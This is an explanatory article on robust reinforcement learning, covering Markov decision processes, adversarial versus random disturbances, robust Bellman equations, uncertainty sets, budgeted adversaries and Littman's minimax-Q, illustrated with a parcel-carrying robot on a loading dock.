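# Robust reinforcement learning against adversaries and random failures

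## Reinforcement learning and the two ways to model what goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. In the usual vocabulary, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the program is an agent that interacts with an environment, which is everything outside it. The agent uses its policy to choose an action, the environment responds, and a reward function scores the result. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

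Much of this training takes place in simulators, which never quite match the real world. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a policy learned under ideal conditions may fail catastrophically after small changes or deliberate interference. Robust reinforcement learning tries to produce policies that keep working despite such changes or interference, without further training. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft controller that has to cope with different configurations and weather.

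Robust algorithms have so far only partly solved the problem. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 algorithms, some robust and some standard, under 220 disturbed conditions and compared the two groups on a normalised score. The robust algorithms did better at each of four levels of severity, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest, and both groups' scores fell as severity increased.

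### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a four-legged robot carries parcels along a loading dock with a drop on one side. It reads its sensors and sends commands to its motors many times a second. It receives a reward for progress and a large penalty if it falls.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The robot's state therefore has to include its velocities as well as its posture, because what happens next from a given posture depends on whether the robot is rising or falling.

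A policy, written π, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) points out that γ can also be read as the chance that the task continues after each step. Because the transitions are random, the return is too, so the agent maximises the expected return, R(π, P). The same policy π earns a different expected return if the transition probabilities P change, which is what makes robustness difficult.

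### Values, and how an agent learns them

The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over every possible next state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states according to their probabilities. A state's value is the value of its best action. An agent that knows Q can therefore act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

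If P is known, a computer can start from arbitrary guesses and apply the equation over and over. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard proof that the largest error shrinks at least by the factor γ with each round. But the robot's builders rarely know P. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, gets by without it. After each real or simulated step from s to s′, with reward r, the agent adjusts one entry of its table:

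new Q(s, a) = (1 − β) × old Q(s, a) + β × [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate β sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 8, γ is 0.9 and β is 0.1. The bracket comes to 8.2, and the estimate rises from 5 to 5.32. The transition probabilities don't appear in the update because likely next states occur often in the agent's experience and so affect the estimate often. The estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls slowly enough.

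Q-learning stores no separate policy; the agent reads its action off the Q-values. That suits a short list of actions. It suits the dock robot badly, since each of its motors accepts any torque within a range and finding the best combination is a search problem in itself. Actor-critic methods store two things instead. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate of V. At each step the actor picks an action, the environment returns r and s′, and the critic computes the temporal-difference error:

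δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means the step went better than the critic predicted. The critic then raises its estimate for s, and the actor makes that action more likely in s. A negative δ has the opposite effect. As *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) explains, both updates use δ, each with its own learning rate. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) calls this design the basis of many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which use neural networks in place of tables.

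### A worn motor and a person who pushes

So far we have assumed that P is the same in training and in use. Now suppose one of the robot's motors wears out, so that one command in fifty never reaches the joint. The motor is as likely to drop a command beside the edge as on the open floor. This is a random failure, meaning a disturbance drawn from a probability distribution that doesn't depend on what would hurt the robot.

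A person pushing the robot could wait until it has two feet in the air next to the drop. That person is an adversary, an opponent who chooses the disturbance to lower the agent's return. Chen and colleagues include both random and adversarial disturbances in their test software. The stochastic mode samples errors from a specified distribution, while the adversarial mode uses the current state to compute a bounded disturbance meant to counter the policy.

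An adversary differs from a random failure in choosing when to disturb the robot. A passer-by may accidentally bump into the robot just as hard as an adversary would shove it, but most accidental bumps happen where the robot stands firmly. The type of fault doesn't distinguish the two, since someone who jams the motor's signal at chosen moments is also an adversary.

### Why an opponent calls for random play

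Game theory supplies the model for an opponent of this sort. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example, with these rewards for the agent:

| | Agent plays rock | Agent plays paper | Agent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Opponent plays paper | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opponent plays scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 |

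In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays the same move loses every round to an opponent who notices. An opponent can also exploit an agent that only favors one move. For example, an agent that plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

Against an opponent who knows its probabilities, the agent does best by playing each move a third of the time. Its expected score is then 0 whatever the opponent does. In general, the agent's expected score against rock is its probability of playing paper minus its probability of playing scissors. Against paper it is scissors minus rock, and against scissors it is rock minus paper. These three scores always add up to zero, so the lowest cannot be above zero, and it equals zero only when all three probabilities are equal.

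Littman generalises this to the minimax objective, which judges each policy by its return against the opponent that lowers that return most, and picks the policy with the highest such return. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a game in which both players move at once may not, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. If the dock robot always braces to the left, the person can push from the right. When the players take turns and see each other's moves, a deterministic policy is again good enough. Littman's zero-sum Markov game combines the two models by adding to an MDP a second player who minimises the return that the first maximises. His minimax-Q algorithm adapts Q-learning to this game.

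### Two objectives

The two kinds of disturbance lead to two different targets for training. If D is a probability distribution over the transition models the robot might meet, the designer can maximise the expected return over it:

choose π to maximise E[R(π, P)], with P drawn from D

If U is a set of transition models that the designer wants to allow for (the uncertainty set), the designer can maximise the smallest expected return anywhere in the set:

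choose π to maximise the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in U

The minimax formula still includes randomness, because R is an expectation over the robot's random transitions. The minimum is taken only over models.

Invented numbers for the dock illustrate how much the objectives can differ. The robot can take a short route along the edge or a longer one by the wall.

| Expected return | Along the edge | By the wall |
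|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 10 | 7 |
| Worn motor | 4 | 6 |
| Push at the worst moment | −20 | 5 |

If the motor malfunctions on one trip in ten and nobody ever pushes, the edge route averages 9.4 and the wall route 6.9, so the expected-return objective selects the edge. If the allowed set includes the push, the minimax objective selects the wall however rare pushes are, because the wall's worst-case return is 5 and the edge's is −20. The expected-return objective selects the wall only if somebody pushes on more than one trip in eleven.

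The average objective needs probabilities, while the minimax objective needs only the set of things that could happen. Designers can choose either badly. Domain randomisation, the most common way to train for the average, draws the simulator's physical parameters at random, and *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that its success depends on the ranges the designer picks. With the minimax objective, if the set includes a shove strong enough to topple the robot anywhere on the dock, the best policy may be to stay in the charging bay.

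### The adversary is often imaginary

Designers train robots against an invented adversary to guard against errors in their own models, even though most of these robots will never face a real adversary. They do this when they can estimate roughly how large the errors might be but not how likely each one is.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2000) models what goes wrong as an imagined "disturber" that applies the worst disturbance it can while the actor looks for the best control. The method, called actor-disturber-critic, is meant to protect against both outside disturbances and modelling errors. The test task, which had no real adversary, was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. The controller handled changes in the pendulum's weight and friction that made a standard controller fail.

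Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that a modelling error can be viewed as an extra force. A robot carrying two kilograms more than its simulator assumed moves as though something were pressing down on it and resisting each change of speed. A policy that has learned to handle a range of well-aimed forces will therefore handle many such errors, even if no one listed them in advance.

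The same approach works when the model is estimated from data. Grand-Clément starts from transition probabilities estimated from a finite set of observations and notes that a policy optimized for the estimate may do badly under probabilities very close to it. He therefore defines a set of models around the estimate and lets an adversary, sometimes called "Nature" in the literature, choose from it. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy has at least a 95% chance of earning no less than its worst-case return over the set. This guarantee doesn't require a probability distribution over the models in the set. However, the policy also guards against combinations of changes that a random fault, such as a worn gearbox, would not produce.

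### Nominal, average and worst-case performance

A trained policy has at least three scores. Nominal performance is its expected return when no disturbance occurs. Average performance is its expected return over a stated distribution of disturbances. Worst-case performance is its expected return under the most harmful disturbance that the model allows. In the dock example, the edge route scores 10, 9.4 and −20.

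Nominal success rates are a poor guide to performance under disturbance. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, found nominal success rates between 63.8% and 98.5%. Changes made to the scene before the task began reduced the averages to between 33.9% and 71.2%. Disturbances also changed the models' rankings. FastWAM scored higher than π0.5 in undisturbed tests (97.8% against 93.3%) but lower when the changes came during the task (70.1% against 73.8%).

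Average and worst-case scores can diverge just as clearly. Zouitine and colleagues trained simulated walking and running robots by several methods, then tested them across a grid of body masses and surface friction levels. They scaled the scores so that TD3, a standard actor-critic method trained on the unaltered robot, gets 0 and M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that picks the physical parameters, gets 1. RARL is Pinto and colleagues' method.

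| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no preparation) | 0 | 0 |
| RARL (adversary applies forces) | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 (adversary picks parameters) | 1 | 1 |

RARL scores better than TD3 in the worst case but worse on average, so reporting only one of these scores would be misleading. Domain randomisation does not train for the worst case, yet its worst-case score was better than RARL's, so a method's training objective does not determine how it ranks in testing. However, the gap between domain randomisation and RARL is well within the spread across training runs, and their order could change with more runs. The worst-case score also covers only the disturbances on the test grid. An adversary that could search between those points, or change the disturbance during an episode, might find something worse.

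## Specifying the disturbance: where it enters, how often, and who chooses it

Part of M2TD3's lead over RARL in the tests by Zouitine and colleagues may come from training on the same kind of disturbance used in the tests, rather than from a better learning method. Before training, designers decide which part of the system the disturbance affects, how long it lasts, and what an adversary knows when it acts. These choices also determine whether the best policy needs memory and whether a computer can find it in reasonable time.

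### Where the disturbance enters

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which a "disruptor" can interfere at several points of each step. The environment produces a state s and a reward r. An observation disruptor may alter both, so the agent sees s̃ and r̃. The agent then chooses an action a based on s̃. Before the environment carries out the action, an action disruptor may change a to ã, and an environment disruptor may change the transition probabilities or the reward function. The agent's score is based on the r it earned, not the r̃ it saw.

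| Channel | Example on the loading dock | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The camera puts the edge 10 cm too far away | The policy receives s̃ instead of s |
| Reward | The progress counter counts some steps twice | The learning update uses r̃ instead of r |
| Action | A worn motor drops a command | The environment carries out ã instead of a |
| Dynamics | The floor is wet | P differs from the nominal model P₀ |

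Some of these channels reduce to others. If the worn motor drops one command in fifty, the robot behaves exactly as if it had a healthy motor and slightly different transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = 0.98 × P₀(s′ | s, a) + 0.02 × P₀(s′ | s, no command)

A method that handles uncertain transition probabilities therefore also handles action faults of this kind. Reward disturbances matter only while the agent is learning, because a finished policy chooses actions based only on the state.

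The damage from a false observation, by contrast, depends on the policy. Nobody can use the camera to fool a robot that walks the same way whatever the camera shows. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, express this with the set of actions that an attacker can induce. The attacker may replace the true state s by any s̃ within a distance ε of it, so the set is

Ω(s, π) = { π(s̃) : ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε }

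Suppose the dock robot turns away whenever it estimates that the edge is less than 30 cm away, and otherwise walks straight on. An attacker who can shift that estimate by 10 cm in either direction controls the robot's choice when the true distance is between 20 and 40 cm. At 15 cm or 50 cm, the attacker can't change the choice.

With Ω in hand, the designer can work out how badly an attack on the observations could go. Xu and colleagues study constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent must keep a cumulative cost, such as the cost of collisions, below a limit while it collects reward. For a fixed policy, the highest cost that an attacker can cause satisfies a variant of the Bellman equation:

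Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max over a′ in Ω(s′, π) of Q_c(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost. Xu and colleagues prove that repeated application converges to a single answer. The hard part is finding Ω. When the policy is a neural network, they approximate the set with convex relaxation, which bounds a network's possible outputs over a range of inputs. Ω also changes with every training update because it depends on the policy.

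### How often it happens and how long it lasts

A "10% failure rate" can describe two very different robots. Suppose one robot loses its command at each step with probability 10%, independently of other steps, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The chance of an episode without a failure is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so nominal performance hardly matters for this robot. About 94% of episodes contain between 5 and 15 failures, and a thousand training episodes give the robot about 10,000 lost commands to learn from.

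Now suppose that a joint breaks in one episode out of ten and stays broken until the end. Nominal performance matters a great deal, because the other nine episodes run without any disturbance. After a break, the robot has to finish the trip on three good legs. A thousand training episodes contain only about a hundred such cases. A constant chance of breaking at each step would have to be about 0.1% to produce this rate, a hundred times lower than the first robot's.

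The two faults also need different models. Independent lost commands can be included in the transition probabilities, as with the worn motor. A broken joint, however, affects what happens at later steps, so the state has to record whether the joint works. If no sensor reports the break, the policy has to infer it from how the robot moves, which it cannot do if it uses only the latest sensor readings.

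Grand-Clément gives a small example of how memory can help. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1, the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the choice. The agent doesn't know which action is the good one. If the adversary must decide this once and keep it fixed, the agent can choose at random the first time, see the result, and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this gives an expected return of at least 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory, which keeps choosing at random. If the adversary can swap the two actions before every choice, the agent can't learn anything useful from past results, and the most it can guarantee is 2.37.

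If a designer models a permanent fault as one that an adversary can choose again at every step, the resulting guarantee is still valid but lower than necessary. Gu and colleagues let users of their benchmark set the timing of a disturbance separately from its type. The disturbance can occur at every step, once per episode, or at fixed or random intervals, and either throughout training or only in the final test.

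Other disturbances build up gradually. Xu and colleagues model an attacker whose false observations drift. Let pₜ be the shift that the attacker adds to the observation at step t. The change from one step to the next has a limit bₜ, which grows with the size of the previous shift:

‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ bₜ, where bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + c‖pₜ₋₁‖

The constant c lies between 0 and 1. If the limit starts at 1 cm and c is 0.1, the attacker can shift the apparent edge of the dock by 1 cm at the first step, then by 2.1, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.2 cm, reaching the 10 cm maximum at the sixth step. The error resembles that of a camera slowly coming loose. Without the coupling, the attacker could jump from 10 cm in one direction to 10 cm in the other in a single step.

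For the same maximum shift ε, coupling only removes options from the attacker, so a policy with a true worst-case guarantee against every sequence of shifts up to ε is also safe against drifting ones. Xu and colleagues criticise defences that protect one action at a time, because an action that is safe now may still lead to a state in which the next false observation does great harm. In their experiments on four tasks, training for coupled attacks lowered the safety cost under such attacks by a factor of up to 190.77.

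### What the adversary knows when it acts

In a single round of the two-action example, where the good action earns a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, the agent's guaranteed score depends entirely on what the agent and the adversary each know.

| When the adversary decides which action is good | Best deterministic policy | Best random policy |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the agent's action | 0 | 0 |
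| Knowing the agent's probabilities, but before the action | 0 | ½ |
| Before the agent, who sees the decision | 1 | 1 |

If the agent picks the first action with probability x, an adversary who knows x but not the chosen action can limit the agent's expected reward to the smaller of x and 1 − x. This limit is 0 for any deterministic policy and ½ if the agent flips a fair coin. Randomizing helps only in this row of the table. It doesn't help if the adversary sees the action before choosing the disturbance, and an agent that sees the disturbance before acting doesn't need to randomize.

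A robust MDP replaces the known transition probabilities of an MDP with an uncertainty set, and the same difference appears in the shape of that set. The set is state-action-rectangular if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state-action pair independently. It is state-rectangular if the adversary chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may constrain each other. The two-action example is state-rectangular, because making one action bad makes the other good. If the set were state-action-rectangular, the adversary could make both actions bad, and the agent would do exactly as badly as against an adversary who sees its action first.

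Grand-Clément turns this observation into an exact correspondence with zero-sum Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as stochastic games. A state-action-rectangular robust MDP corresponds to a game in which the agent and adversary take turns. The agent moves from state s to an intermediate state (s, a) by choosing a. The adversary then chooses the transition probabilities, and the next state is drawn from them. Each original step takes two moves, so the discount factor per move is √γ. As in other games of this kind, a deterministic policy is enough.

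State-rectangular robust MDPs correspond to games with simultaneous moves if any mixture of two allowed models is also allowed. The agent draws an action while the adversary fixes the transition probabilities for all the actions in that state. The best policy may then have to be random, and its probabilities can be irrational. In one two-state problem that Grand-Clément works out, the best policy picks one action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73, and guarantees a return of about 0.85, while either action on its own guarantees 0. The agent seldom needs to mix many actions, because a mixture of at most d + 1 is enough when d independent unknown numbers describe the uncertainty at a state.

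An adversary might also have to commit before it learns the current state, so it must act on a guess about that state. Grand-Clément shows that in this case the agent's best policy can depend on the time as well as the state.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proves that the correspondence with alternate-move games works in both directions when each uncertainty set is a polytope, meaning the set of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. The translation preserves the probability distribution of the agent's reward up to a constant scale factor, so it also holds for objectives other than the mean, such as conditional value at risk, the average return over a specified worst fraction of outcomes.

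The translation also carries over the difficulty of games. Latha and colleagues show that solving these robust MDPs is as hard as solving simple stochastic games, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The difficulty matters when γ is very close to 1, because the standard methods slow down as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. The problem is much harder if the agent cannot observe the full state. In that case, no algorithm can always decide whether the agent can guarantee a given expected discounted reward, although algorithms can approximate the best guarantee to any desired precision.

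### The uncertainty set and the robust Bellman equation

When the nominal model P₀ is estimated from data, the designer usually allows every distribution within some distance of it, with a smaller distance for actions that have more data. U(s, a) denotes the set of distributions allowed after action a in state s.

Robust MDPs go back to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. As Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, recount, two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that state-action-rectangular sets allow efficient computation. The Bellman equation needs only one change, a minimum over the allowed distributions:

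V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

The minimum is often easy to find. Suppose an action leads to next states worth 10, 4 and −20 with nominal probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the adversary may move up to 0.1 of probability between outcomes. The adversary moves the full 0.1 from the best outcome to the worst, which lowers the average value of the next state from 7.6 to 4.6.

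Robust value iteration applies the new equation repeatedly. To see it work, give the dock robot two gaits. The fast gait earns 1 per step and the careful gait 0.6. Both carry a 5% risk of falling at each step, but on a bad floor the risk of the fast gait can rise to as much as 20%. A fall ends the episode with no further reward. With γ = 0.9, the value of being upright satisfies

V = max{ 1 + 0.9 × 0.80 × V, 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V }

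The first expression is the value of the fast gait under its worst allowed risk, and the second is the value of the careful gait. Starting from V = 0, the first six rounds give 1, 1.72, 2.24, 2.61, 2.88 and 3.07, and the fast gait has the higher value in each. In the seventh round the careful gait is better, by 3.23 to 3.21, because the estimated future return is now large enough to be worth protecting. The estimates then climb towards 4.14. A robot that always used the fast gait would have a worst-case return of 3.57. If the risk were known to be 5%, the fast gait would be better, with a return of 6.90.

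As in an ordinary MDP, the largest error falls to at most γ times its previous value in every round. Grand-Clément also gives a stopping rule. With γ = 0.9, once no state's value changes by more than 0.001 in a round, every value is within 0.01 of its limit. A policy that follows those values has a worst-case return within 0.18 of the best possible.

For state-rectangular sets, which Wiesemann and colleagues studied in 2013, the agent chooses probabilities π(a | s) instead of a single action, and the adversary chooses from a joint set U(s):

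V(s) = max over π of min over P in U(s) of Σ π(a | s) × { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

The outer sum runs over the actions. Each update now requires solving a small zero-sum game at every state, whereas the state-action-rectangular version only computes one number per action and takes the largest.

### What changes when states share an unknown

Both equations assume that the adversary can choose separately for each state, which is often false. Suppose the robot has to carry a tall parcel along the dock in two legs, and the wind comes either from the sea or from the land. The first leg succeeds only with a sea wind and the second only with a land wind. On each leg, the wind comes from the sea with the same probability p, which is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

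If p is the same for both legs, the robot completes the trip with probability p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and falls to a minimum of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 when p is at either end of its range, 0.2 or 0.8. An adversary who can choose p separately for each leg can set it to 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Each leg then succeeds with probability 0.2 and the whole trip with probability 0.04, a quarter of the minimum for a fixed p, even though the range of p is the same.

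The name "rectangular" comes from plotting the value of p on the first leg against its value on the second. Separate choices fill a square, while a shared p allows only the square's diagonal. More generally, an uncertainty set is state-rectangular if combining any two of its models, using the first model's probabilities in some states and the second's in the rest, always gives another model in the set. Goyal and Grand-Clement give a minimal example that fails this test, in which two states have the same unknown distribution over next states. The smallest rectangular set containing all the models in their example also includes models where the two distributions differ.

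Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary can choose again at every step after seeing the state, any uncertainty set has the same effect as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The robot's correct worst case is therefore 0.04 if an opponent controls the wind from one leg to the next, and 0.16 if p is unknown but stays the same throughout. For an unknown payload or a misjudged friction coefficient, it is usually more accurate to assume a constant value.

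The constant version is also much harder to compute. Wiesemann and colleagues showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Even computing the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows with a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors.

In one example, a traveller with no decisions to make moves among n towns linked by one-way roads and earns 1 on every visit to the home town, including the start. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to make visits home rare. The probabilities on the roads out of each town add up to 1, and an extra rule requires the same of the roads into it. Under this rule, the average time between visits home cannot exceed n steps. The return therefore cannot fall below 1 / (1 − γⁿ), and the adversary reaches this bound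 only if the traveller comes home exactly every n steps. That requires a round trip that visits every town once. Deciding whether a road network contains such a trip is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast way to compute worst-case returns would also solve that problem. Without the extra rule, the adversary's task is easy because it can choose the probabilities out of each town separately and, if the map allows, trap the traveller in a loop that avoids home.

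With coupled sets, the best policy may need memory, because the agent can learn about the shared unknown as it acts. Coupling also means that a policy that is best from one starting state may not be best when the starting state is random.

Goyal and Grand-Clement looked for coupled sets that are still tractable. In their factor model, the transition probabilities for every state and action are a weighted average of a few shared distributions, called factors. The weights are known, and the adversary chooses each factor from its own set, so one choice affects many states at once. They proved that some deterministic policy is optimal and gave an efficient algorithm for finding it. In their experiments, this policy performed better than one trained for a state-rectangular set.

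Grand-Clément's later notes describe limits on what the coupling achieves. The algorithm relies on rewards that don't depend on the next state, and without that condition evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. But under the same condition, every policy has the same worst-case return over the factor set as over the smallest state-action-rectangular set that contains it. This is because a factor that makes bad next states as likely as possible is the worst one for every state that uses it, so sharing factors between states doesn't weaken the adversary. Coupling protects a policy only when the worst choices for different states conflict, as on the windy dock, where the two legs are vulnerable to opposite winds. The advantage in the 2018 experiments must therefore have come from how much each individual distribution could vary.

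### An adversary who can strike only k times

Another way to rule out unlikely combinations of errors is to limit how many states can be affected. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) lets the parameters of any state take any value in the uncertainty set, but caps the number of states whose parameters differ from the nominal model. Suppose a model has 100 states and the estimate for each is badly wrong with probability 2%, independently of the others. A rectangular set allows for all 100 errors at once, but with probability above 98% no more than five estimates are wrong, so a cap of five covers nearly every case. Choosing the cap takes some idea of how common errors are, but the method needs no probability distribution over the parameters themselves. Mannor and colleagues contrast it on this point with Bayesian and similar approaches.

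Grand-Clément describes a sequential version that counts deviations during an episode instead of states. The agent and the adversary both know the nominal model P₀ and the budget k. At each step, the agent sees the state and the number of deviations so far, then chooses an action. The adversary sees the action and either leaves P₀ in place or uses one unit of its budget to substitute another distribution from U(s, a). Once the budget runs out, P₀ applies from then on.

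These rules produce an alternate-move game once the state includes the remaining budget. Write j for the number of deviations left. The agent's value is

V(s, j) = max over a of Q(s, a, j)

With no budget left, Q is the ordinary Q-function of the nominal problem:

Q(s, a, 0) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) V(s′, 0)

With j of at least 1, the adversary takes the better of its two options:

Q(s, a, j) = r(s, a) + γ × min{ Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) V(s′, j), min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, j − 1) }

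The first term inside the braces is the expected value if the adversary waits and keeps its budget. The second is the value if it strikes and has j − 1 deviations left. A computer can solve the problem one layer at a time, finding V(s, 0) as in any MDP, using the result to find V(s, 1), and continuing up to V(s, k). The limit multiplies the number of states by k + 1.

For the robot with two gaits, a strike means a step on which the adversary raises the fast gait's risk of falling from 5% to 20%. The careful gait gives it nothing to attack. The equations produce these values:

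| Budget k | Worst-case return | Best gait while the full budget remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal problem) | 6.90 | Fast |
| 1 | 5.97 | Fast |
| 2 | 5.30 | Fast |
| 3 | 4.81 | Fast |
| 4 | 4.47 | Fast |
| 5 | 4.21 | Fast |
| 6 or more | 4.14 | Careful |
| No limit | 4.14 | Careful |

When the adversary has a budget of up to five strikes, the robot does best to walk fast and accept them, and the adversary uses them up on the first steps. With a budget of six or more, walking fast until the strikes run out is worse than walking carefully, so the robot switches to the careful gait. Its guarantee then equals the one from robust value iteration.

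The same pattern holds in general. A larger budget can never help the agent, because the adversary need not use all of it. An adversary with k deviations can also match an unlimited one for at least the first k steps, and discounting makes later steps matter less. The equations imply that each extra unit of budget multiplies the largest gap to the full worst case by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, a budget of 22 closes at least 90% of that gap. With γ = 0.99, the same guarantee requires a budget of 230, so in tasks with a long horizon a moderate budget can do much less damage than an unlimited one.

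The equations also assume that the agent can count the strikes. Grand-Clément questions this, because the agent sees only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it. The agent can detect a power cut or a move to a state that P₀ rules out, but a near-fall on the dock could be either a strike or bad luck that P₀ already includes. If the robot cannot tell which, the remaining budget becomes a hidden part of the state, and a policy that relies on knowing it cannot be used unchanged.

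## Learning against an opponent with a few actions: minimax-Q

Unlike robust value iteration and the equations for k strikes, minimax-Q (Littman, 1994) does not need a model of the transition probabilities. The agent learns by playing, provided it can see the opponent's action after each step. The method suits zero-sum games in which both players choose at the same moment from a short list of actions.

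### The update and the linear program

In place of Q(s, a), minimax-Q stores Q(s, a, o), where o is the opponent's action. This is the return the agent can expect if the players choose a and o now and play optimally afterwards. The agent also stores a value V(s) and a list of action probabilities π(s, ·) for each state. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from π(s, ·). With a fixed probability, it explores by picking an action uniformly at random instead.
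2. It observes the opponent's action o, the reward r and the next state s′.
3. It adjusts one entry of the table, with learning rate β:

 new Q(s, a, o) = (1 − β) × old Q(s, a, o) + β × [r + γV(s′)]

4. It recomputes π(s, ·) and V(s) from the entries for state s:

 V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

5. It lowers β slightly.

In step 4, the agent solves a small game like rock-paper-scissors, with the Q-values as payoffs. It can do this by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The agent chooses action probabilities π(a) that maximise a guaranteed score v. For each opponent action o, Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o) must be at least v. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The largest possible v becomes V(s).

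Suppose the dock robot can brace against a push from the left or from the right, and its table for the current state holds these values:

| | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Brace left | 6 | 2 |
| Brace right | 1 | 5 |

If the robot braces left with probability p, its expected value is 1 + 5p against a push from the left and 5 − 3p against a push from the right. The smaller of these two values is largest when they are equal, at p = ½, so V(s) is 3.5.

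Now suppose the robot braces left, the person pushes from the right, and the robot keeps its balance better than its table entry implied. The reward is 1.5 and the next state has a value of 5. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the bracket in the update comes to 6, and the entry rises from 2 to 4. The robot's expected value against a push from the right becomes 5 − p, which equals 1 + 5p at p = ⅔. The robot now braces left two-thirds of the time, and V(s) rises to 4.33.

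An ordinary Q-learner ignores the opponent's action o. If the person had pushed equally often from each side, the learner would average across each row of the updated table, get 5 for bracing left and 3 for bracing right, and always brace left. A person who noticed this could push from the right every time and limit the learner to 4.

The agent needs to see o only during training, because afterwards it draws its actions from its stored probabilities. In a simulator, the designer controls the opponent and can record its moves, but a robot learning on a real dock might not be able to tell a shove from a slip.

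### Convergence and cost

Littman had no proof in 1994 that the estimates converge, but *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) provided one. The central step is to show that solving the small game never magnifies errors. If no entry in a payoff table is off by more than 1, the score of any fixed mixture of actions is off by at most 1 against each opponent action, so the best guaranteed score is also off by at most 1. In the dock example, one entry rose by 2 and the value rose by only 0.83. The discount factor then shrinks the errors, as in an ordinary MDP.

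The theorem requires finite numbers of states and actions, γ below 1, and rewards with finite variance. As in Q-learning, the agent must keep exploring, so that it updates every combination of s, a and o infinitely often. For each combination, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n at the nth update satisfies this. Littman's 1994 schedule did not, because it shrank β by the same factor at every step, which gives the rates a finite sum.

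The proof covers a family of algorithms, and Szepesvári and Littman (1999) published a more general account of the method in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. But the proof describes behaviour only in the limit, which reveals little about a finite run. Bab and Brafman (2008) complained in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* that such theorems give no clue to practical performance. Lee (2023) later analysed the algorithm's behaviour over a finite number of steps in *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*.

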